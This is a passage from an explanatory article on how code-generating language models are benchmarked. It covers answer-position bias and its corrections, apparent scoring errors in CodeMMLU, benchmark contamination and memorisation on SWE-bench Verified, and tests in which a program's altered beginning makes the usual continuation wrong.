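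Models also place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), nearly all of the models put the correct answer at D too rarely. When the options had no letters, they put it first more often, so position matters as well as the letter. This is another reason to shuffle the options.

### Correcting for order

The easiest correction is to distribute the correct answers evenly among the option letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) compared one run balanced this way with the average of four runs, one for each position of the correct answer, and the results were very close. Balancing corrects only the overall score, though, and a model may still get an individual question right because it favors that letter.

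Asking each question with its options in several orders gives more information, but the tester has to decide how to combine the answers. Averaging them would give DeepSeek-Coder 33B a score of 53.7%. Requiring a correct answer in every order, as Lin and colleagues did for CodeReviewQA, would give it at most 1.2%. Random guessing would get all four orders right on one question in 256, or 0.4%, so the strict rule makes the model look little better than guessing.

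The strict rule fits the working definition of understanding, because reordering the options doesn't change what the program does, so the model should still choose the same answer. The average across orders is better for estimating how much a biased model knows. A tester who has run all the orders can publish both scores without further runs.

A third method, PriDe, from Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favors each letter by asking a few questions with the options in several orders. It then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by these preferences. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, so it would answer A. If its usual preferences are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others, division gives 1.00, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.50, and the answer becomes B.

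Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that these corrections fix different problems. They split position bias into two parts:

- The **flip rate** is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the order changes.
- The **positional skew** is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters, measured as a standard deviation.

A common measure of bias is the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter. If each option appears equally often in each place, this equals the share of questions on which the model's answer depends on option order, multiplied by the standard deviation of its letter choices on those questions. Two very different models can therefore have the same result. Suppose one model's answer depends on order on 10% of questions, and it always chooses A on them. Another's depends on order on half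 of the questions, where it chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Both models choose A in 32.5% of all answers and each other letter in 22.5%, so the measure is 0.043 for both, even though order affects the second model's answers on five times as many questions.

Ok and colleagues tested the corrections on 41 openly available models from 2024 and 2025. Moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, but the models changed their answers on almost as many questions as they did without it.

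Another correction is to ask each question twice, once with the options reversed, and multiply the two probabilities that each option receives. This reduced the difference to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. With PriDe applied first, the difference fell to 5.3 points.

Asking in both directions also raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, much of the gain in consistency came from repeated wrong answers, as the share of questions on which models gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

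### Answers that the scorer may have missed

A tester also has to determine which option the model chose, either by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as its first token or by letting it write a reply and searching that for the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods and argued that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than first-token probabilities suggest.

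CodeMMLU took each model's answers from its written replies. Nguyen Manh and colleagues searched each reply for a directly stated letter or a phrase such as "answer is B", and marked any reply they couldn't parse as unanswered. A model that wrote "I would pick the second one" would get no credit, even if the second option was correct.

This may explain some of CodeMMLU's strange results. The next table compares models' completion scores (in percent) from the main results with those from the experiment on key positions.

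| Model | Main results | Lowest and highest with the key at A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.9 | 62.8 and 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | 0.0 | 39.0 and 74.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 42.7 | 0.0 and 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 70.1 and 80.5 |

Each model's score on the main test should fall roughly between its lowest and highest scores in the other experiment, however the main test distributed correct answers among the option positions. Claude 3 Sonnet's 4.9% is far outside that range. Ignorance can't explain DeepSeek-Coder's score of zero either, because random guessing would get all 164 questions wrong less than once in a billion billion attempts. These models most likely answered in a form that the scorer did not recognise. This is an inference, because the published tables don't include counts of unanswered questions, and the two experiments may also have used different prompts.

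Uneven placement of the correct answers could explain other results. If CodeLlama-7B-Python behaved the same way in both experiments, the correct answer must have been B for at least 37% of the questions in the main test. This is weak evidence of uneven placement, because other models' results differ greatly between the two experiments.

The older models' repair percentages don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 76. They do match a simple average of two scores, one on 39 questions and one on 37, presumably the Python and Java halves of the set. Qwen2 0.5B's 74.74%, for example, is the average of 33 out of 39 and 24 out of 37. That makes 57 correct answers, one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave.

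With step-by-step prompting, CodeLlama-7B-Python has a repair score of 51.35%. The only results that fit this score are 39 out of 39 correct in one half of the test and 1 out of 37 in the other. Both halves come from the same collection of short programs, so no plausible skill at repair would produce such a split. A model that kept choosing the same letter could produce it if that letter was the correct answer to nearly all the questions in one half and hardly any in the other. Another CodeLlama model scored zero on completion and fill-in questions and 100% on repair. This explanation can't be confirmed without knowing which letters were correct, but it would also account for a tiny model beating Claude.

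The oddest fill-in scores are 92.02% for Llama 3 70B, in the version without instruction training, and 94.65% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with 54.39% for GPT-4o. Both Llama scores also appear in the table of step-by-step results, as do two other fill-in scores, 76.00% and 4.93%. With 2,129 questions, four such matches are almost certainly not a coincidence. Somebody probably copied figures into the wrong table, and readers can't tell which table is right.

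### What 76 questions can show

Even with perfect scoring, a small set of questions gives an imprecise result. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it answers *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60% accuracy on 76 questions, that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 76), or 5.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, on each side. On the 2,129 fill-in questions, the interval for a model like GPT-4o extends about 2 points on each side.

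The 11-point margin is probably too small. All of CodeMMLU's repair questions come from the 40 QuixBugs programs, most of which must appear in both Python and Java. If a model always got both versions right or both wrong, the set would contain only about 40 independent questions, and the margin would be about 15 points. Asking each question with its options in 24 orders reduces the effect of order but adds no new programs.

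Comparing two models is even harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 56 repair questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 45, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so even this lead could be due to chance.

A better test compares the models question by question, because only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. If there were 15 of these, Claude must have got 13 right and the other model 2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If there were 35, the split was 23 to 12, and the chance is about 9%. The published percentages don't show how many there were.

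### Does step-by-step prompting lower scores?

In Nguyen Manh and colleagues' tables, asking models to think step by step had mixed effects on their CodeMMLU scores. They nevertheless reported that it consistently made models worse, and the first version of their paper, from 2024, described this as the overall trend across 48 models. A consistent drop would be surprising, because students who traced code on paper usually did better than those who wrote nothing. The figures below are percentages, with the score for a direct answer first.

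| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 67.7 → 24.4 | 76.8 → 69.5 | 26.8 → 85.4 |
| Fill in the blank | 54.4 → 44.8 | 29.3 → 39.4 | 3.7 → 47.4 |
| Repair | 59.2 → 38.5 | 38.2 → 48.8 | 0.0 → 77.5 |
| Predicting what happens when code runs | 51.3 → 57.4 | 36.7 → 42.0 | 3.7 → 3.1 |

GPT-3.5 improved on three of the four tasks, and GPT-4o improved on the one that most obviously calls for tracing. DeepSeek-Coder's rise from zero to 77.5% on repair is too large for better reasoning to explain. More likely, the new prompt changed the form of its answers, or the correct options were in different positions.

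GPT-4o's losses may have a similar cause. Its repair score of 38.46% is only possible if it fixed 30 out of 39 programs in one language and 0 out of 37 in the other. A model that can repair three-quarters of the programs in one language is unlikely to fail on every program in another, so the zero probably comes from an error in running or scoring that half of the test.

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" and didn't specify how to state the final answer. In one printed example, GPT-4o ends with "The correct answer should be:" and the option. This wording differs slightly from the phrase the scorer searched for. When the prompt instead included a solved example ending in "The answer is", GPT-4o scored 86.6% on completion questions and 79.1% on fill-in questions.

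Some of the losses were real changes of answer. One question asks for the name for converting a basic Java value, such as a whole number, into an object. Answering directly, GPT-4o chose "autoboxing", the answer marked correct. Thinking step by step, it chose "boxing", reasoning that autoboxing means an automatic conversion and the question doesn't specify one. That is a defensible reading of a vague question, so this loss is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with code.

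Nguyen Manh and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, on both fill-in questions (33.3% against 41.3%) and repair (42.1% against 51.3%). But o3-mini, another reasoning model, had the best overall score of any model they tested, so reasoning didn't consistently lower scores, even among the models of early 2025.

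Later evidence comes from subjects other than code. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning usually helped models when they saw the full question. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse on MMLU when it reasoned at length, and suggested that it overthinks easy questions. A fair test on code would need a prompt that fixes the form of the final answer, correct answers spread evenly across the options, and a count of the replies that the scorer could not read.

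## Answers remembered from training data

A language model can fill a blank correctly because it saw the finished program during training. If the program appears often enough in the training data, the model may learn it word for word. A model that has memorized the corrected version of a program can also answer a repair question by writing it out, without finding the fault.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) give a clear case of memorization in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* It comes from Defects4J, a 2014 collection of real bugs from popular Java projects, and involves a function that replaces several pieces of text at once, after estimating how much longer the result will be. An older model, codegen-multi, received the start of the function and wrote the rest exactly as it appears in the corrected file, including the comments. One line was `increase += 3 * greater;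 // assume 3 matches`. The 3 is the original programmer's rough guess, so it can't be worked out from the rest of the code.

### How much of the material is public

The answers to CodeMMLU's fill-in, completion and repair questions could all have been in a model's training data, because solutions to the source problems are public. Programmers post LeetCode solutions widely online, and OpenAI published the HumanEval solutions with the problems in 2021. QuixBugs and Defects4J include corrected programs alongside the faulty ones.

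Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched for 83 programming benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, a model they chose because that data is public. Software flagged 6,643 pairs of similar texts, and a team of eight decided which were real copies. On average, only 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks were in the training data, along with 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. But all of QuixBugs was there, and the researchers name the use of sites such as LeetCode as one cause of high leakage.

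On APPS, a large set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times as high on problems that had leaked into its training data as on the rest. Memorization may not fully explain the gap, because people are probably more likely to post solutions to easy and popular problems.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a copy. Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real problems from Python projects, in StarCoder's data. Wu, He and colleagues (*BenchChecker*, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code, for the fixes themselves and found 78.9% of them. A fix can appear in training data as a few ordinary lines of a current project, with nothing to mark it as the answer to a test question.

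### New wrong options around a public answer

Nguyen Manh and colleagues accept that a completely leak-free benchmark is virtually impossible. To limit the effect of leaks, they turned the public problems into multiple-choice questions with new distractors. The question as a whole is new, but the correct answer is still the public line. A model that has memorized `return gcd(b, a % b)` from QuixBugs can pick it out from any number of unfamiliar alternatives. If anything, the new distractors help the model, because the correct answer may be the only option that appeared in that place in its training data.

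Choosing the correct line from a list also requires less memorization than writing it. A model that has memorized a line too weakly to reproduce it may still give it a higher probability than three altered copies.

### CodeMMLU's two checks for leakage

Nguyen Manh and colleagues also tested for leakage directly, with two measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

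perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) )

Here *t* is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model assigns three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Text that the model has memorized has a perplexity close to 1.

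The other measure is five-token accuracy. The tester joins each question to its answer, picks several starting points in the combined text, and has the model predict the next five tokens from each:

accuracy = exact predictions / (number of texts × starting points per text)

With 200 texts and five starting points in each, 140 exact predictions would give 14%. The table compares CodeMMLU with two other coding benchmarks.

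| Model | Perplexity: CodeScope | CodeApex | CodeMMLU | Five-token accuracy: CodeScope | CodeApex | CodeMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 25.1% | 17.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 9.4 | 57.4 | 28.2% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.9 | 12.0 | 1,419.5 | 24.9% | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 123.2 | 197.3 | 22.2% | 13.1% | 6.5% |

CodeMMLU has the highest perplexity and the lowest five-token accuracy for every model. Nguyen Manh and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark is reliable.

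Figures from Ramos and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They ran the same kinds of measure on two of the same models, using files from 2024 GitHub projects that the models had probably never seen. Their average surprisals convert to the perplexities below.

| Text | Mistral 7B: perplexity | Five-token accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity | Five-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
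| New Python code | 1.9 | 50% | 2.1 | 41% |
| New Java code | 2.1 | 51% | 2.9 | 38% |
| CodeMMLU | 16.3 | 14% | 197.3 | 7% |

Code that is probably new to these models has a perplexity of only 2 or 3, so novelty can't explain a perplexity of 16, let alone 197. The two groups may have differed in details, such as how much earlier text the model saw, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

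The question format is a more likely cause. Few texts contain four lettered versions of the same line, three of them deliberately wrong. Memorising the correct answer could even raise the perplexity of the question, because a model that had memorised `gcd` would give a very low probability to the distractor `return gcd(a, a % b)`, and the average includes that probability.

A single average for the whole benchmark also hides memorisation of small sets of questions. The 76 repair questions make up 0.4% of CodeMMLU's 19,912, so a model could have memorised all of them without visibly changing the average. A better check would put the correct answer back into its original program and measure the model's surprisal on that line alone, then do the same for similar programs written after the model's training.

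### Memorised bug fixes

Ramos and colleagues came closer to this check. They compared each model's results on the corrected files from five bug collections with its results on the 2024 code. On Defects4J, codegen-multi predicted 82% of the five-token sequences exactly, against 48% on new Java code. Its perplexity was 1.2 on Defects4J and 2.3 on the new code. The newer Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller difference in exact predictions, at 51% against 41%.

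A ten-point difference could have other causes. Old, famous projects may contain more predictable code than new ones. Measuring whole files is also a problem, because a corrected file is usually almost identical to the faulty one, so a model that had seen only the faulty version would still score very well.

Wu and colleagues tested how well surprisal identifies individual fixes that were in a model's training data, using models whose training data they could search. Given one fix from SWE-bench Verified that was in StarCoder2's training data and another that was not, average surprisal would identify the one in the training data 46.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It did better at recognising whole projects, at 76.5%. One of the fixes only replaces `= 1` with `= right`, so the average surprisal of the code around it stays almost the same.

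A reassuring surprisal score is therefore very weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a particular answer, so testers have started asking models for things they could hardly know unless the test was in their training data.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. On SWE-bench Verified, they named a correct file 60% to 76% of the time.

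To find out how much of this came from memorizing the benchmark, Liang and colleagues repeated the test on five other groups of problems. They also separately scored the reports that contained no file paths or import statements, since these could give away the answer. The table shows the two strongest models' scores in percent. It leaves out two groups, one in C# and one with much shorter task descriptions.

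| Source of the problems | o3, all reports | o3, no path clues | Claude 4 Opus, all reports | Claude 4 Opus, no path clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 73 | 66 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 63 | 71 | 65 |
| Newer reports, same projects | 59 | 50 | 56 | 47 |
| Other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 | 56 | 42 |

However, a model can learn a lot about a project without memorizing the answer to a test question. Many developers who use Django, a popular tool for building websites, could tell that a report about `ModelBackend.authenticate()` concerns `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The models did worse on newer reports from the same projects, which is some evidence that general knowledge of the projects doesn't fully explain their results. But the drop could have other causes. Developers may have moved or added files since the models' training, and the reports in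 SWE-bench Verified are unusually clear because human reviewers picked them for that.

The other popular projects include PyTorch, which is very large. Liang and colleagues give no file counts for this group, so there may just have been more wrong files to choose from in its problems.

Bug reports can still contain hints after path clues are removed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent on SWE-bench, in which 32.67% of the bug reports contained the complete solution.

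Two further tests checked whether models remembered the code itself. In one, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and had the models rewrite them from the bug report, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the real function. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer reports from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified but had named the right file 68% of the time, so naming files evidently doesn't depend on being able to reproduce the code.

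Liang and colleagues also checked whether these answers were closer to the corrected function or the faulty one. The Claude models' answers were closer to the corrected version on SWE-bench Verified, but on newer reports six of the eight models wrote something closer to the faulty version. One would expect this if the models had learned each project as it stood at training time, with the old fixes but not the newer ones.

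In the last test, the models got only the code leading up to each change, with no bug report. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These numbers are harder to interpret because some fixes are a single routine line that any good model might guess, and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on newer problems for comparison.

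### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

OpenAI, which had put together SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both contamination and unfair tests. The two problems are connected because a model that has seen the real fix has an advantage when a hidden test requires something the bug report never mentions.

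In one such problem, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added the setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it could only have known from outside the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set, for up to 15 turns each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one complete fix from only the problem's identification number. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in a pattern so that Django rejects usernames ending in a line break, and the model also got the line numbers right. GPT-5.2 got a hint about what should happen when `username` is missing, and its answer also included the fix's check for a missing `password`, which the hint did not mention.

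GPT-5 was given the correct fixes and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems produced such examples. Recall under persistent questioning also doesn't show that a model relies on memory when it solves the problem normally.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each bug report to the models piece by piece, from general to specific, while human experts watched for correct details that a model gave before being shown them. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled code from the fix or details of its tests on more than 18%. The first figure includes correct guesses at file and function names, so the Django developer's objection applies to it. The second is better evidence, but neither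 is compared with results on problems that the models can't have seen.

None of this measures how much contamination raises scores. Wu and colleagues tried to measure that in October 2026. They first checked whether a project was in a model's training data by giving the model code that leads up to a rare word used repeatedly in that project and counting how often it produced the word. If a model has a 10% chance of producing the word for an unfamiliar project, it would do so six or more times in 20 attempts only about 1% of the time. They then treated a problem as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

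The leading agent, which used the model Doubao-Seed, had solved 394 of the 500 problems (78.8%). It solved 130 of the 174 that remained after the contaminated ones were removed (74.7%). However, the remaining problems are harder on average, and 14% of them would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. Weighting the results to match the original mix of difficulty raises the score to 77.6%, which removes most of the drop.

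Wu and colleagues emphasise the one-to-four-hour problems, where the scores of all ten leading agents fell by more than a fifth. The Doubao agent, for example, solved 10 of the 17 contaminated problems and 9 of the 25 others, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the fixes are also old enough that every recent model could have been trained on them. The problems that count as clean are therefore mostly ones whose fixes developers later rewrote or removed, and these may be unusual in other ways.

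Training on a fix doesn't guarantee that an agent will solve the problem, either. All ten agents failed on 30 problems whose fixes had probably been in their training data. In 16 of these, they didn't find the code that needed fixing.

There is good evidence that recent models remember some of the answers, but the evidence on how many points this adds to their scores is weak. The benchmark's reputation has suffered anyway, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

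### Keeping the answers out of training data

A tester can use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems from after its release, and it solved 17.3%, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The new problems may be harder, so the difference isn't a measure of memorisation. New projects can also contain older code. Wu and colleagues' method sometimes reported that a model had seen a project created after the model's training data ended, and 90.3% of these false alarms came mainly from reused older code. Chen and colleagues add that sets of recent problems tend to be small and narrow, and each set stays new only until the next generation of models.

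Newly inserted bugs, like those in *Breakpoint*, are unfamiliar to a model, but if the code is public, the model may still fix them by recalling the original version. Inserting the bugs into unpublished programs would avoid this.

OpenAI recommends password-protecting test questions and adding "canary strings", unique pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them, and they don't help when the answer also appears in an ordinary public project. Fully private questions are safer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

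In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning of models had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no complete fixes recalled from memory. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken, mostly because of unfair or incomplete tests and unclear instructions, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write problems specifically for testing models, which would also mean that the answers weren't already in public code.

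Changing the names in a familiar program, or rewriting its code without changing its behaviour, makes the remembered version harder to use. Chen and colleagues found that such edits lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified but not on problems newer than the model. The edits take little effort and work on existing benchmarks, but a model may still recognise the algorithm. Scores may also fall only because the new names are less helpful than the old ones.

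## Tasks in which the usual code is the wrong answer

A tester can make a remembered answer wrong, rather than just harder to use, by setting up the program so that the code that usually comes next fails. Only a solver that has worked out what this particular program does can then finish it correctly.

The Python function below takes a list of deposits and withdrawals on an account that starts empty. It should return true if the balance ever falls below zero.

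```
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
        ____________
            return True
    return False
```

In the usual version, the fourth line is `balance += op` and the missing line is `if balance < 0:`. Here `+=` has become `-=`, so `balance` holds the negative of the real balance. After a deposit of 1 it holds −1, and the usual line would report an overdraft that never happened. The correct line is `if balance > 0:`.

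The averaging program of 1983 used the same trick. The correct line was odd because an earlier line was odd.

### Finishing a program that starts with a mistake

The account function comes from Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, who call this task buggy-code completion. The model gets a specification and the beginning of a program, and has to produce a whole program that meets the specification. The beginning contains a "potential bug". Suppose an original beginning *s*, followed by a continuation *c*, meets the specification. A small edit that turns *s* into *s′* is a potential bug if *s′* followed by the same *c* does not meet it. In the account function, *s* ends with `balance += op`, *s′* ends with `balance -= op`, and *c* starts with `if balance < 0:`.

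Dinh and colleagues built two sets of questions. For the first, they took the HumanEval solutions and changed one operator at a time to its opposite, such as `+` to `-` or `>=` to `<`. They kept a change only if the program then failed a test. They then cut the program off at every possible point after the change, so a change on line 3 of an eight-line solution gave five questions. This produced 1,896 questions from 107 problems. Because 180 of the questions came from one problem, they averaged the scores within each problem before averaging across problems.

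The second set uses real mistakes. Dinh and colleagues paired a contestant's rejected submission on a programming site with a later accepted one, and took the first half of each. The halves had to differ by fewer than 20 characters, which made it likely that the difference was a bug fix and not a rewrite. The researchers checked 492 pairs by hand and discarded 200, mostly because the rejected half did so little that a model could ignore it.

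One of the remaining 292 pairs concerns an invented language in which nouns ending in "s" take "es" in the plural and all others take "s". The contestant wrote `if s[len(s)-1] != s:`, forgetting the quotation marks around the last `s`. The line compares the last letter of the word with the whole word, so the program turns "bus" into "buss".

The table shows the percentage of each model's first attempts that passed all the tests when it started from the original beginning, the altered one, or none. CodeGen and InCoder are openly available models from 2022, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

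| Model | Changed operators: original | Altered | None | Contest mistakes: original | Altered | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 0.35 | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen 2 | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| CodeGen 16 | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| InCoder 1 | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder 6 | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

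Every model did worse with an altered beginning than with none. The larger models did somewhat better, but even CodeGen 16 failed more than 90% of the time.

Dinh and colleagues then looked at the changed-operator questions on which CodeGen 2 succeeded with the original beginning and failed with the altered one. In 90% of them, its most common continuation was the same for both beginnings. This is a clear failure by the working definition of understanding, because the edit changed the program's behaviour but not the model's answer. In the rest, the most common continuation changed, but the model still couldn't finish the program.

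Another experiment attached the continuations written for altered beginnings to the original beginnings. On the changed-operator set, 40.8% of CodeGen 2's continuations then passed, not far below the 54.9% it scored when it saw the original, so it had mostly been finishing the usual program. On the contest set only 4.6% passed, so ignoring the mistake can't be the whole explanation there. The real mistakes seem to have led the model to write code that was wrong after either beginning.

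### Letting something rewrite the beginning

A continuation can't remove a bug from the lines above it, so Dinh and colleagues also tried methods that could. One completed the program with CodeGen and then ran a separate repair model, RealiT, on the result. Another first looked for a suspicious line, rewrote it with InCoder 6, and then generated a continuation.

The line chosen for rewriting was the one containing the token with the highest score. A token's score was the probability of the model's top choice at that position minus the probability the model gave the token actually there. If the model gave `==` a probability of 0.01 and its top choice, `!=`, a probability of 0.95, then `==` scored 0.94. This method found the altered line about 82% of the time in the changed-operator set and 53% in the contest set.

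| Method, with CodeGen 2 | Changed operators: altered beginning | Original beginning | Contest mistakes: altered beginning | Original beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the code as given | 3.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 | 37.8 |
| Rewrite a line, then continue | 24.9 | 49.6 | 7.2 | 37.0 |
| Continue, then repair | 23.6 | 27.7 | 4.7 | 19.4 |

Rewriting helped a lot with changed operators, the kind of bug RealiT was designed to fix. On the contest mistakes, neither method did as well as discarding the beginning, which scored 8.6%. Repairing afterwards also broke many correct programs.

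The gains from rewriting a line are weak evidence of understanding, because the method looks for unusual code rather than code that behaves wrongly. In the averaging program of 1983, it would probably flag `Sum := -99999` and replace it with `Sum := 0`. If the program also used the usual counter, it would then work for most inputs only if someone added the missing check for the stop signal.

### Is an altered beginning wrong?

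An obvious objection to the test is that an unfinished program can't have a bug, because whether a line is a mistake depends on the code that comes next. For example, `balance -= op` isn't a mistake when followed by `if balance > 0:`. Dinh and colleagues accept this, so they refer to potential bugs and define them relative to a particular original program.

They also give a case in which CodeGen 2 found a suitable continuation. The function is the familiar one that checks whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a threshold. It loops over every pair of positions, and the original uses `if idx != idx2:` to avoid comparing a number with itself. The altered version has `if idx == idx2:`. With the usual continuation, the function would compare each number only with itself, find a difference of zero, and return true for any non-empty list. CodeGen instead wrote `continue`, which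 skips to the next pair, and put the comparison after the `if` block. The result is correct and arguably as natural as the original.

So the objection doesn't invalidate the test. If a suitable continuation exists, a solver who understands the code has a chance to find it, which makes the question better than one with no solution. But the two sets contain both kinds of question. In 25 of the 292 contest questions, the altered half is bound to print a wrong answer for some input, so no continuation can pass. For most of the others, a determined programmer could restart the calculation with new variables, but few people would write code like that, and a model trained on ordinary code would rarely do so.

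So nobody knows what a perfect solver would score by continuing the altered beginnings, and the 3.1% shouldn't be read as a score out of a possible 100. Models did relatively well when the changed operator was on or near the last line they saw, perhaps because there was less code after it to work around. A tester could avoid the problem by trying to write a reasonable continuation for every altered beginning and discarding the questions for which none exists, as the 1983 experimenters did in effect with `Count := -1`.

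### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with the models of 2025 or 2026, but three studies come close.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to a line that had once been faulty in a real Java project, and asked them to write that line. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' errors were identical to the old bug, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. But the code before the line was unaltered, so nothing in it made the usual line wrong. The bugs also came from Defects4J, so the models may have been reproducing a memorized copy of the faulty version.

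*Success is in the Details* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changed the specification instead of the code. It altered a few words in easy contest problems so that the old solution no longer worked. For example, changing "add one" to "double one" meant that it no longer mattered which number the program changed. Experienced contestants checked that the new problems were solvable and about as hard as the old ones. Most models scored more than 10% lower on the 186 altered problems, and their most common error was to solve the original problem. The drop was smaller for models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the altered problems than on the originals. The tendency to solve the familiar problem was therefore already weakening in the better models of 2024 and early 2025, at least when the change was in the written description.

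The closest of the three, *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), concerns code that was correct in its original program but is wrong in a new one. Suppose a program stores several yes-or-no settings in a single number, with 1, 2, 4 and so on each standing for one setting. To combine two such numbers, it should use `|`, which switches on every setting that is on in either. A programmer who searches for a way to combine two values may find `+`, which often gives the same result. Both operators turn 1 and 2 into 3, but `1 | 1` is 1 while `1 + 1` is 2, which stands for a different setting.

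Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the surrounding program and three versions of the borrowed code. When the operator was left blank, the model correctly wrote `|`. When the operator was `-`, which is plainly wrong, the model replaced it with `|`. When the operator was `+`, the model kept it and gave it a probability of 100%. The model could evidently work out which operator the program needed, but it didn't do so when the existing one looked normal.

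One example is weak evidence, so the researchers generated 3,683 such bugs. They had language models rewrite parts of working programs without seeing the surrounding code, and kept the versions that failed the programs' tests. Kimi-K2, the best of the four models tested, fixed 52.47% of the bugs, and the models often copied the faulty code into their answers. This method selects for code that a language model would write by default, so the questions are probably harder for models than for people. Because this is a repair task, the model may change any of the code, so it isn't unfairly required to continue a bad beginning.

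### Swapped built-in names

Python lets programmers reassign its built-in names. Normally `len(x)` returns the length of `x` and `print(x)` displays it. After the line `len, print = print, len`, each name refers to the other function, so the code to display the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 questions built from functions in public projects, each with a written description and at least two built-in names. A line added before each function swaps two of those names. The two candidate endings are the function's original body, which the swap makes wrong, and the same body with the two names exchanged, which is correct.

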